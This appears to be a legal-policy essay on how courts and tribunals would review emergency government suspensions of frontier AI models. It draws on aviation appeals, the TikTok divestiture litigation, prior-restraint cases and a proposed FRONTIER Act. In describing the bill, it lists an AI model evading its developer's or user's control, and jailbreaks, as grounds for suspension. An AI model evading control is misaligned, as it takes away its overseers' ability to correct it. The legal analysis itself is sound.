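The FAA can instead suspend an aircraft's design certificate, as it did with the DC-10 for 37 days in 1979 after a crash in Chicago. But most of the board's emergency cases concern what a particular certificate holder did, such as flying without a valid medical certificate. A dispute over whether an AI model is safe for anyone to use is more like the grounding of the 737 MAX, for which the law provided no tribunal. Congress would have to prevent an AI agency from bypassing a tribunal in the same way, by calling its decision a general safety order.

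### A tribunal for AI models

No detailed proposal from 2025 or 2026 appears to give AI developers an independent board of appeal. The FRONTIER Act would use a hearing officer in the Commerce Department. The proposal in War on the Rocks would require independent validation, which might involve the same kinds of experts as an appeal board but isn't an appeal.

The June export controls illustrate how fast the aviation timetable would be. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter on the evening of Friday 12 June and would have had until Tuesday 16 June to contest the emergency. Allowing for a weekend and a public holiday, a ruling would have been due by 24 June, six days before the controls ended. If Anthropic had appealed on 16 June, the hearing would have been due by mid-July and the final decision by mid-August. That is much faster than the DC Circuit's 200 days in the supply-chain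 case, but only the emergency ruling would have come while the controls were in force.

Under the board's present test, Anthropic would probably have lost that ruling, because the law judge would have assumed that the jailbreak worked as officials described. Like the pilot's second drug test, proof that Anthropic had since blocked the jailbreak would have been its best evidence, if it could produce that proof within two working days. Its argument that other public models could find the same flaws might also have counted, because it concerned the urgency of the ban and not only the truth of the allegation.

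An AI tribunal could presume less in the agency's favor than the aviation board does. It could accept the agency's test result unless the developer identified a specific flaw, and in that case have its own staff rerun the test. Five days might be enough to rerun a test, though no law judge could re-examine years of training records that quickly. The staff would need computing power and access to the model, so the suspension order would have to let the developer keep a copy running for them.

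Finding staff would be difficult. The aviation board has a steady caseload. Its five members received 41 appeals in the 2013 fiscal year, according to ACUS, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure. Disputes over frontier models might arise only once or twice a year, too rarely to keep good engineers occupied. Congress could instead keep a list of experts to call on when needed, but many of the best candidates would have worked for the developer or one of its rivals.

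Aviation law also offers a partial answer to the problem of classified tests. Under section 46111, the FAA must act against a certificate holder whom the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) identifies as a possible threat. A US citizen can then have a hearing and appeal to a panel whose members have security clearances, can see all the relevant documents, and don't work for the TSA. A similar panel with technical training could catch mistakes in a classified test report, though the developer still might not see the report.

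Independence is harder to guarantee. By law, the president can remove members of the aviation board only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but President Trump removed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before Brown's term ended. Members of an AI tribunal would be under more pressure, since a single ruling could put a model that the White House considered dangerous back into use. If Congress also made the tribunal's findings conclusive, as the aviation board's are, a developer that lost before a compliant tribunal would find it very hard to get a court to reconsider the facts.

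## The TikTok law: a fast court timetable and free-speech claims

In April 2024 Congress required the sale of the US business of TikTok, a video app with a Chinese parent company, ByteDance. The law sent every challenge straight to the DC Circuit, whereas aviation law sends a disputed suspension to a specialist board before any court considers it. The Supreme Court gave the final ruling less than nine months after Congress passed the law, and two days before a ban was due to begin. TikTok mainly argued that the law violated freedom of speech, and an AI developer might make the same claim if the government blocked its model.

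### One court and a fixed date

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act bars app stores and hosting companies from supporting an app that China, Russia, Iran or North Korea controls. Congress named TikTok and ByteDance in the Act and gave them 270 days to separate. The president could extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days, if a sale was well advanced. He can also add other large apps to the ban after publishing a notice and reporting to Congress, and the 270 days then run from his decision.

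Section 3 of the Act gives the DC Circuit exclusive jurisdiction. A challenger had 165 days from enactment to contest the Act itself, and has 90 days to contest any later decision under it. As the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains, the parties had to present their evidence and arguments directly to the appeals court, without going through a trial court.

Congress set no deadline for a ruling and no standard of review. The missing standard didn't matter to TikTok, which brought only constitutional claims, but it could matter to a company that the president later adds to the ban. Courts do not treat the president as an agency under the APA, so that company probably couldn't argue that his decision was arbitrary and capricious. An AI developer would have the same problem if Congress let the president personally block models and didn't say how courts should review his decisions.

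### From signature to final ruling in 268 days

| Date | Step | Days since the previous step | Days since signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | President Biden signs the Act | – | 0 |
| 7 May | TikTok sues in the DC Circuit | 13 | 13 |
| 28 May | The court sets a schedule | 21 | 34 |
| 16 September | Argument in the DC Circuit | 111 | 145 |
| 6 December | The DC Circuit upholds the Act | 81 | 226 |
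| 13 December | The DC Circuit refuses to pause the ban | 7 | 233 |
| 16 December | TikTok applies to the Supreme Court | 3 | 236 |
| 18 December | The Supreme Court takes the case | 2 | 238 |
| 10 January 2025 | Argument in the Supreme Court | 23 | 261 |
| 17 January | The Supreme Court upholds the Act | 7 | 268 |
| 19 January | The ban takes effect | 2 | 270 |

The fixed date gave both sides a reason to cooperate. On 17 May the Justice Department and TikTok jointly asked for a ruling by 6 December, which would leave time for Supreme Court review. TikTok expected such a schedule to spare it from seeking a preliminary injunction, according to the Reuters report *US, TikTok seek fast-track schedule, ruling by Dec. 6 on potential ban* in Lincoln Daily News. The DC Circuit set dates for every brief and refused to hear motions that might end the case early, so the parties had to put those arguments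 in their main briefs. The court also heard a challenge from a group of TikTok creators on the same schedule. They had sued on 14 May, according to *US court to hear challenges to potential TikTok ban in September* (Shepardson, 2024). The court ruled on 6 December.

TikTok also gained time by suing early. If it had used all 165 days it had to file, it would have sued on 6 October, only 105 days before the ban.

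The DC Circuit took 213 days from filing to judgment, slightly longer than the 200 days in Anthropic's supply-chain case. The big time savings came from skipping the trial court and from the Supreme Court's quick review, which ended 42 days after the DC Circuit's judgment. More important for the company, TikTok stayed online throughout the case because the law had a delayed start date. The delay had the same effect as a stay, but TikTok didn't have to prove anything to get it.

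As the ban's start date approached, interim relief was as hard to get as in other cases. On 9 December, TikTok asked the DC Circuit to pause the ban while it went to the Supreme Court. Blake Chandlee, one of its executives, estimated that TikTok would lose about a third of its daily US users and 29% of its target for global advertising revenue in 2025 if it shut down for a month. He based the user figure on how many people had come back after 30 days away from the app. An AI developer could make a similar estimate from its own records, which would be better evidence of irreparable injury than a general claim about losing ground to competitors. But the DC Circuit refused the pause without discussing Chandlee's estimate. It said that Congress had set a "firm 270-day clock", and that TikTok had found no case in which a court upheld a law and then suspended it during an appeal.

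The Supreme Court never ruled on interim relief either. According to its docket, it put off the request for an injunction and took up the whole case, with opening briefs due nine days later, on 27 December. Justice Neil Gorsuch complained that the justices had a fortnight to resolve a major dispute, and said he could not be as certain as he would like. His colleagues said the short timetable was a reason to read their ruling narrowly.

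The ban had little practical effect. TikTok went offline but returned almost immediately, as Wiggin's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) describes. On 20 January, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the Act for 75 days.

Congress could copy this timetable for AI models only where the danger is not immediate. A 270-day delay was reasonable when the concern was that China would gradually collect Americans' data. If an agency thought criminals were already using a model to attack hospitals, the same delay would leave the public at risk for most of a year while courts reviewed the case.

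### How the judges treated the government's predictions

Courts usually test a law that restricts speech in one of two ways. They apply strict scrutiny to laws that target speech because of its content. The government must then prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work about as well. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to other laws that burden speech. Such a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

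In the DC Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), Judge Douglas Ginsburg assumed that strict scrutiny applied and held that the Act passed it. Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan thought intermediate scrutiny was the right test and reached the same result. In the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the justices weren't sure that the First Amendment applied, but they assumed that it did, used intermediate scrutiny, and upheld the Act without a dissent.

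The government had predicted that China might force ByteDance to hand over data on 170 million American users and might secretly change which videos those users saw.

TikTok disputed the prediction that China might use the app to get Americans' data, arguing that China had easier ways to spy. The Supreme Court held that it owed "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions and asked whether this one was a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. The Court found that it was, even if China had never used TikTok in this way, because China had spent years collecting data on Americans, its laws let it demand data from companies, and TikTok could copy everything in a user's contact list if the user allowed access.

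The evidence of content manipulation was weaker. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, and relied on what ByteDance had done in other countries. The DC Circuit still accepted the government's prediction of manipulation, noting that TikTok had never squarely denied manipulating content at China's direction. The Supreme Court did not decide the issue because it found that Congress would have passed the Act over data concerns alone. Justice Gorsuch welcomed that restraint because "covert content manipulation" could equally describe the choices of any newspaper editor.

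TikTok also argued that officials had misunderstood its proposed safeguards. It had offered to put its US operations in a separate company, have the software firm Oracle inspect its code, and let the government shut the app down in certain circumstances. Ginsburg treated nearly all of the alleged misunderstandings as disagreements about judgement rather than fact. For example, the government didn't deny that Oracle would inspect the code but doubted that inspection would be enough, and he would not second-guess that doubt. He added that TikTok would have lost even if he had resolved every supposed factual dispute in its favour.

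A factual dispute over a test of an AI model would be harder to avoid, and an appeals court that hears a case first has no ordinary procedure for questioning witnesses. TikTok asked for a special master, an outside expert who can find facts for a court, but the DC Circuit decided the case without one. A statute that sends AI disputes straight to an appeals court should specify who will resolve disagreements about the tests.

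The government also filed classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. Both courts said they relied only on the public record. That record was enough to uphold the Act, so the judges did not have to decide whether they could use the secret evidence. Gorsuch wrote that the Court had "no business" considering secret evidence in the case, and suggested that Congress might create a fair way to handle it. But neither court held that judges may never consider such evidence, so *Ralls*, which lets the government withhold classified material, still stands.

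Critics disagree about how demanding the DC Circuit was. Lyons (2024), in *What's Next After Court Upholds TikTok Ban*, calls the Act one of the rare laws to survive strict scrutiny. Goldman, in *DC Circuit Says the TikTok Ban Is Censorship, But Upholds It Anyway*, finds the ruling troubling and sees it as a sign of how flexible judges are about censorship. Ginsburg repeatedly uses the word "deference", which supports Goldman's complaint because strict scrutiny normally leaves little room for deference.

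Government lawyers in an AI case would rely heavily on these rulings, but the government had advantages in 2024 that an agency acting alone would lack. Both parties in Congress had voted for the Act after two administrations had studied the problem, and officials had negotiated with TikTok for more than two years. When President Trump tried to ban TikTok by executive order in 2020, two federal courts blocked the ban before it took effect because he had exceeded his powers under an emergency economic law. The Supreme Court also stressed that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

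The DC Circuit rejected some users' claim that the Act was a prior restraint, because TikTok could show exactly the same videos under a new owner. By contrast, if an agency bans an AI model outright, nobody can lawfully offer its answers, even under a new owner.

### Licensing speech: *Freedman* and *Littleton*

Zvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* described federal control of AI releases as "prior restraint" after the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to its Mythos model. He used the term for any system in which developers need permission to release a model. In constitutional law, the term applies only to restraints on speech, which are subject to strict procedural rules.

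Most of those rules come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who managed a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland agreed that the censors would have approved the film but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the system gave exhibitors too little protection. It held that a state that requires approval for films must meet three conditions:

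- the censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected;
- before a court rules, the censor may hold the film back only for a short, fixed period and only to preserve the status quo;
- a judge must reach a final decision promptly.

In Maryland, the exhibitor had to start the court case, and the law didn't guarantee a quick ruling. A distributor in an earlier case had waited four months for a first ruling.

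If *Freedman* applied to AI models, it would reverse the usual position under the APA, in which the agency acts and the developer has to sue. But later cases have limited *Freedman*. In a 1990 dispute over adult businesses in Dallas, Justice O'Connor's leading opinion dropped the requirement that the city start the court case, reasoning that an owner whose whole business depends on a licence has every reason to sue, and the same reasoning applies to most AI developers.

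*City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004) clarified that "promptly" applies to the court's decision as well as to the applicant's access to court. An adult bookshop in Colorado had opened without applying for a licence and challenged the city's rules. The Supreme Court rejected the city's argument that it only had to let an applicant reach a court quickly. It nevertheless upheld the rules without requiring a special timetable, because the city used fairly objective criteria, such as whether the applicant had paid taxes, and Colorado's judges could speed up a case when necessary.

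An AI agency would struggle to rely on that part of *Littleton*. Whether a model poses an unacceptable danger is a matter of judgement, and an official could use that discretion to punish a company for its views. The agency's better precedent is *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), about permits for large events in parks. The Supreme Court held that a licensing system unrelated to the content of speech does not need *Freedman*'s safeguards, though it does need clear standards and effective judicial review. Much therefore depends on whether a court thinks the agency is objecting to the content of a model's output.

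### A bomb and an encryption program

*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the closest precedent for dangerous technical information. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued to stop it under the Atomic Energy Act, although Morland had no access to secret documents. Federal judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He thought the article might help another country build a bomb sooner, though he accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide. He weighed the magazine's loss of freedom if he wrongly blocked the article against the risk of contributing to nuclear war if he wrongly allowed it.

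No appeals court decided whether Warren was right. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper in Madison published a letter containing similar information, and the magazine printed the article about six months late. Warren's reasoning would appeal to a judge who feared that a model could help someone start an epidemic. But his was only one trial judge's ruling, and few examples are as extreme as the hydrogen bomb.

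The Supreme Court had been much less receptive to the government in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, which concerned newspapers' publication of a secret history of the Vietnam War. It ruled for the newspapers 15 days after the government first sued, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint. The case shows how fast all three levels of federal court can move when judges think each day of delay does constitutional harm.

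*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) concerned an encryption program called Snuffle, which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein had written as a graduate student. He wanted to publish its source code, the version that programmers write and read, but officials told him that he needed an export licence. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the export rules did not meet the requirements of *Freedman* because they had no firm time limit, gave officials almost unlimited discretion and did not allow ordinary judicial review. Anthropic could have made similar objections to the June export controls.

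But later in 1999 the full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case, withdrew the panel's opinion and barred lawyers from citing it as precedent in the circuit's courts. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the full court could rule, and a district judge dismissed the rest of the case in 2003. Mark and Scher treat the opinion as persuasive at most. They read it as denying protection to object code, the version a machine runs, but the panel left that question open.

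Two later decisions carry more weight. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech but that courts must also consider what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, and upheld the order because it targeted the program's function.

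### Weights, answers and research

A developer could claim protection for three different things, and its chances vary a lot between them.

The free-speech claim is strongest for published research. A paper that explains a new training method is ordinary scientific speech, even if a company wrote it. Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, lawful only if the government shows a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. They extend some of this protection to training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them. An order that only suspended a model would leave the developer free to publish its papers, so this claim would help only if officials also tried to suppress the research.

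The free-speech claim is weakest for model weights. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architecture may be expressive but whose lift shafts are purely functional, and they liken the weights to the lift shafts. People don't convey ideas to each other through billions of numbers that none of them can read. A developer that publishes its weights could reply that other researchers study and modify them, much as cryptographers studied Snuffle. That would probably make the claim arguable but not successful, since under *Corley* the government could still restrict what the weights do. A company that keeps its weights secret can't really make the claim.

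Most disputes would therefore be about the model's answers. The First Amendment protects people's right to receive information as well as to speak. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court applied that principle to foreign communist propaganda, though its authors had no constitutional rights to assert. Someone who uses a model to draft a political speech is also plainly speaking through it. Mark and Scher think courts will probably protect answers as an extension of the user's speech, without giving the model any rights. A developer could add that it makes editorial choices when it trains a model to refuse some requests and handle others carefully. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), holding that social media companies speak when they choose which posts to show.

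Few judges have directly considered whether an AI model's output is speech. In a 2025 case in Florida, a mother sued Character.AI after her teenage son, who had used its chatbots heavily, killed himself. Judge Anne Conway let the company raise its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could rule. Judge Lin's 2026 decisions for Anthropic protected the company's public criticism of the Pentagon and did not depend on whether Claude's answers are speech.

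### The case against protection

Legal scholar Peter Salib, whose work Mark and Scher cite, argues that nobody with First Amendment rights is speaking when a model answers a question. The developer does not know what the model will say and often would not agree with it. The user asked for the answer but did not write it, and may be surprised by it. A newspaper editor, by contrast, chooses from articles that people wrote. Justice Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody*, asking whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it hands content decisions to an AI system.

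Models also increasingly act instead of talking. An agent that breaks into a company's network sends a lot of text to other computers, but no one would call the break-in expression. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court applied no First Amendment test when it let New York close a bookshop because of prostitution there. The closure stopped the shop from selling books, but the state's reason had nothing to do with books. An agency could make the same argument about a model it suspends for its hacking ability, even if millions of people also use the model to write letters.

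If courts rejected this view, companies could challenge not only bans but also testing requirements, incident reports and security rules as burdens on speech. Judges would then have to decide how much safety regulation the Constitution allows. Courts have good reason not to exempt every product that produces words from ordinary regulation.

The argument from *Arcara* is convincing for hacking but weaker for advice. If an agency suspends a model because it explains how to grow a dangerous virus, the agency is objecting to the information the model gives people. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court treated a ban on teaching certain skills to terrorist groups as a content-based restriction on speech and applied a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny. It upheld the ban anyway, partly because it gave weight to the government's view of the danger. Salib's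 argument also leaves out the reader. If the government banned a model because it criticized the president, most people would see a free-speech problem, even though no human had written the criticism.

### What would change if the First Amendment applied

Under the APA, a developer has to show that the agency acted unreasonably. If its model's answers were protected speech, the government would instead have to justify the suspension, including why it stopped every use of the model. Under the APA, the government would probably only have to explain why it rejected a partial block. Its best argument would be that users can get around a partial block, which is what officials said about Fable 5.

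A First Amendment claim would also make it easier for a developer to get a stay or an injunction. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), the leading opinion said that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is an irreparable injury. Lost revenue usually isn't, so a speech claim could help the developer meet a requirement that defeats many other applicants. The developer would still have to show that it was likely to win.

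A developer would gain less when challenging the government's predictions. In assessing the concerns about TikTok's data, the justices asked whether the government had drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, which is close to what judges ask about an agency's findings under the APA. Strict scrutiny should be harder for the government to satisfy, yet TikTok lost under that standard too. Courts would probably defer less to a department that had examined a model for a few days than to a Congress that had studied an app for years, but the TikTok rulings give developers little reason to expect judges to decide the scientific questions afresh.

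Mark and Scher expect a licensing system for AI models to survive a First Amendment challenge if it has proper procedural safeguards. The informal arrangements of 2026 would be much harder to defend, because they had no published criteria and no deadlines. Congress could meet most of *Freedman*'s requirements by limiting an emergency suspension to a short, fixed period and requiring a prompt ruling from a judge. It doesn't need to wait for the courts to decide whether the First Amendment covers AI models.

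## The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders and their review

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would put the kind of fixed time limit that *Freedman* requires on emergency suspensions, but it would not guarantee a prompt ruling from a judge. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement that it was dangerous, and courts could not hear most challenges during that time. The Secretary could then issue a final order lasting 90 days, which the developer could challenge in the DC district court. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026, three weeks after the export controls on Anthropic's models ended.

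### What the Secretary must find

The Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, however small the company. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

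- giving help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or a user.

The word "imminent" adds less than it seems to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Only the risk has to be present or impending, so the disaster itself could be years away. A model that might help someone build a virus in three years arguably presents a risk today. The developer would reply that Congress can't have meant this, because it would make almost every catastrophic risk imminent. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide the question independently. Courts normally follow a statute's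 own definition, but they sometimes interpret that definition using the ordinary meaning of the defined word, so the developer would have a reasonable argument.

The bill also treats public information awkwardly. Under this bill, Anthropic could have argued that any help Fable 5 gave was publicly available because rival models could find the same software flaws. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if people can get the information from something other than a foundation model, a broad category that includes all frontier models. Government lawyers would say Congress meant to ignore what rival models can do. Otherwise, two equally dangerous models could each protect the other from suspension.

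Section 8 does not require the Secretary to weigh a model's benefits, so a developer could not use the argument that worked for the dinoseb growers. The developer would have a better chance arguing that the Secretary ignored an obvious alternative to a full ban, because the bill expressly allows orders limited to certain users, purposes or safeguards.

The finding must be in writing and state its factual basis and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the department must apply them to the model and attach the results. But Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, and a Secretary who publishes none never has to prepare a technical assessment. Developers could also insist that the department follow any published methods, which gives a cautious Secretary another reason not to publish them.

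Some of the evidence for an order might come from independent verification organizations, licensed firms that the largest developers would have to hire to assess how well they control catastrophic risks. If such a firm decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. A referral would make an order much harder to challenge. The Secretary could act without one, but the developer could then ask why the testers who knew its model best had not reported such a risk.

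### Provisional and final orders

The Secretary could issue a provisional order before making the full finding and before anyone had prepared a technical assessment. The department would normally have to notify the developer first and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. The bill sets no minimum time for the developer to do so, so the department might claim that a few hours were enough. The Secretary could also skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger was too imminent to allow it.

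A provisional order takes effect as soon as the department serves it. It also binds affiliates and anyone who knows about the order and helps the developer break it. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it.

The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or sooner if the Secretary replaces it with a final order. If the developer requests a hearing, the order also lapses seven days after the Secretary decides that request. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order over the same conduct unless the facts are materially different.

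To issue a final order, the Secretary must make the full written finding while the provisional order is still in effect. The Secretary must also wait until the developer has received a hearing decision or let the deadline for requesting a hearing pass. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, by making a new finding on the current facts. The bill provides a hearing only on a provisional order, so a developer could lose its model for a year or more with only one hearing, held in the first few weeks.

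The department would publish final orders and renewals, with redactions, but not provisional orders. Four congressional committees would receive every order within three days.

### The Commerce hearing

The developer has ten days from service to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. A hearing officer chosen by the Secretary may conduct the hearing. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the Secretary bears "the burden of justifying the order". The bill's wording is less demanding, because it requires the Secretary to show only that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

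The bill doesn't define that phrase. Federal contracting rules use it for suspending a supplier, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. In 1972 the DC Circuit compared it to the probable cause police need for an arrest. If that meaning applied here, a single alarming test might be enough even if the department's own scientists disagreed about it. The Secretary would also be judging his or her own order, whereas the FAA has to persuade a separate board.

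The developer would gain more from seeing the evidence. The Secretary must give the developer any technical assessment and "all information" on which he or she relied. The bill makes no exception here for classified material, although it allows redactions in published orders and a classified annex for Congress. Read literally, this requirement would give a developer more than *Ralls* does, including the full report of a classified test. Officials would probably argue that Congress had to be clearer before a company without clearances could see classified material, and a court might agree.

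Even under the literal reading, a Secretary who relied on three failed tests would not have to disclose seven others that the model passed. The developer might learn of those seven only in court, from the administrative record. The bill also gives the developer no express right to question the testers or rerun a test. The APA's formal procedures usually apply only when Congress calls for a hearing "on the record", and this bill does not use those words.

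Requesting a hearing gives the developer some protection against delay. If the Secretary never decides, the department can't issue a final order and the suspension ends on day 45. Agencies face no such consequence for missing most deadlines. But a Secretary who was only a few days late could still decide on day 44 and sign a final order the same day.

### Rescission and penalties

A developer that could fix the problem would probably do better to ask the Secretary to lift the order, which it can do at any time. The order must state the conditions that would end it and describe any corrective action that would work. The Secretary must answer each application within 14 days, and must rescind the order, wholly or partly, once the developer meets those conditions or the imminent risk has otherwise passed. A developer that blocked a jailbreak on day 5 and applied the same day could expect an answer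 by day 19, weeks before it could sue.

The bill does not make clear whether a court could review a refusal. If a final order is in force, the developer could argue that a written refusal is itself a final agency action. If the order is only provisional, the government would object that the developer was asking the judge to review the order, not the refusal. The Secretary can also summarily reject a second application that relies mostly on old facts.

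Anyone who violated an order would risk a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. Running a model throughout a 45-day provisional order could bring penalties of up to $450 million. A willful violation could also bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the Attorney General sued to enforce an order, the judge would have to issue an injunction against a violator without considering whether the violation would cause irreparable harm.

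### What the court could do

A developer would have to bring its challenge in the DC district court, so it could not choose a more sympathetic circuit as the e-cigarette makers did. The judge must set a schedule within ten days of filing and expedite the case "to the greatest possible extent", but has no deadline for ruling. The losing side has 30 days to appeal to the DC Circuit, half the usual time in a case involving the federal government, and that court must also expedite the appeal.

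Filing suit does not suspend the order. The judge could set aside, limit, suspend or stay a final order only after determining that it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The power to limit an order, which the judge in the dinoseb case lacked, would help a developer whose model was dangerous in only one respect, because the judge could permit everything else.

The rule on stays is much harder to meet than the *Nken* test, because the judge would apparently have to decide that the developer *has* won, not just that it is likely to win. A developer could argue that the neighbouring paragraph preserves the ordinary power to grant a stay, because it says that filing a suit does not stay an order "unless the district court orders otherwise". But the government would have the better argument, because the paragraph on stays is more specific. Most judges would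 probably skip the interim stage and set a short timetable for deciding the whole case.

The clause omits the substantial-evidence test, but that should make little difference in the DC Circuit, which treats that test and the arbitrary-or-capricious test as equally demanding. The clause also omits some other grounds in section 706, such as violating the Constitution or skipping a required procedure. "Not in accordance with law" probably covers them, since the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. NextWave* (2003) that "law" in that phrase means any law.

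A judge would defer heavily to the Secretary's prediction that a model might contribute to a catastrophe, as in *Baltimore Gas*. The developer's best arguments would again be about what "imminent" means, whether the department followed the bill's procedures, and whether it answered specific objections to its tests.

### Two timelines

A developer that requests a hearing on the first day can get to court a week earlier than one that waits until the last day. The table shows the case where the Secretary takes all the time allowed to issue a final order and the developer sues immediately.

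| Step | Hearing requested on day 10 | Hearing requested on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional order served | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Commerce decision due | Day 40 | Day 31 |
| Provisional order lapses; final order issued | Day 45 | Day 38 |
| **First day a court may hear a non-constitutional claim** | **Day 45** | **Day 38** |
| Court schedule due | Day 55 | Day 48 |
| Final order lapses unless renewed | Day 135 | Day 128 |
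| Deadline for judgment | None | None |

The Secretary would be unwise to wait until day 45 to sign a final order. A final order is valid only if the provisional order is "in effect" when the Secretary signs it, and the developer could argue that the provisional order had lapsed by day 45. Signing on day 44 would avoid the dispute. The Secretary could also sign earlier, at any time after deciding the hearing request.

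A developer that never requested a hearing might reach court sooner. The deadline for requesting one is day 10, so the Secretary could issue a final order on day 11 and the developer could sue that day. But the developer could not make the Secretary act before day 45. By skipping the hearing, it would also give up its best chance to see the evidence early and the only proceeding in which the department bears the burden of proof.

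If the developer sued on day 45, the judge would have 90 days to rule before the final order lapsed. A ruling that took 37 days, like Judge Harvey's on 2,4,5-T, would come on day 82. One that took 171 days, like Judge Lin's final judgment for Anthropic, would come on day 216. By then the Secretary would have had to renew the order, and the developer would probably have had to revise its case to challenge a new finding based on newer evidence.

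An appeal would take longer still. The bill refers only to appeals from a final judgment, but general federal law also lets parties appeal immediately when a judge refuses an injunction. A developer denied interim relief would have to argue that the general rule still applied in order to appeal immediately.

### Orders that no court could review

Under the bill, no court would have jurisdiction to review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the Secretary rescinded the provisional order or let it lapse before then, no court could ever review it. Had Lutnick imposed the June controls as a provisional order under this bill, Anthropic could not have asked any court to decide whether he had enough evidence or had followed the right procedure, even after the controls ended.

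A Secretary could exploit this gap by suspending a model for 45 days, obtaining concessions and then letting the order lapse. The ban on repeating a provisional order without materially different facts would offer some protection, but a newly discovered jailbreak might count as such a fact. The bill would let the Secretary decide whether it did, and no court could review that decision unless a final order followed.

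An ultra vires claim would probably fail. Under *Changji*, a company can bring one only if Congress has implicitly barred judicial review, and this bill bars it expressly.

The bill makes an exception for a claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's "structure or authority" under the bill, violates the Constitution. A developer could bring such a claim on day 0, and apparently outside Washington. The exception resembles the rule in *Axon v. FTC* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let companies take challenges to an agency's basic structure straight to a trial court. The exception does not clearly cover a complaint about one particular order. Under it, Anthropic could argue that Congress may not let an official suspend models without a hearing, but perhaps not that the Secretary had suspended Fable 5 to punish the company for its opinions. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring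 constitutional claims altogether, so a judge might let the retaliation claim proceed, especially if the order had lapsed and no later review was possible.

The penalties make the gap harder to defend. Suppose a developer keeps its model running for two days despite a provisional order, the order later lapses, and prosecutors bring charges. On a literal reading, no court could consider whether the order was lawful, because review becomes available only after a final order and none was issued. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court let Congress stop defendants from challenging wartime price controls at their criminal trials, but those defendants had been able to challenge the controls beforehand in a special court. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Court held that a deportation order could not be used to prove a crime if the defendants had never had a real chance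 of judicial review. A judge would therefore probably have to let the developer contest the order or dismiss the criminal charges. Congress could close the gap with one sentence allowing a suit once a provisional order ends for any reason.

### Orders that expire before judgment

A developer can challenge a final order, but the order may end before the judge rules. Federal courts decide only live disputes, so a case normally becomes moot when a ruling could no longer help the plaintiff. A developer that sued on day 45 might have its case dismissed on day 136 because its model was back online.

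Courts can still review an order that has expired if the wrong is "capable of repetition, yet evading review". This exception dates from *Southern Pacific Terminal v. ICC* (1911), in which a federal order on railway charges had expired before the Supreme Court could rule. The challenged action must be too short to litigate fully, and there must be a reasonable expectation that the same company will face it again. The DC Circuit has generally treated orders lasting less than two years as short enough, so a 90-day order should easily meet the first requirement.

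It is harder to predict whether the same company would face the same action again. If the developer argues only that the department misread one test of one model, the government can reply that the model is obsolete and nobody will repeat the test. The developer is in a better position if it disputes the meaning of "imminent", because the Secretary could apply the same reading to its next model. This gives developers another reason to lead with legal arguments.

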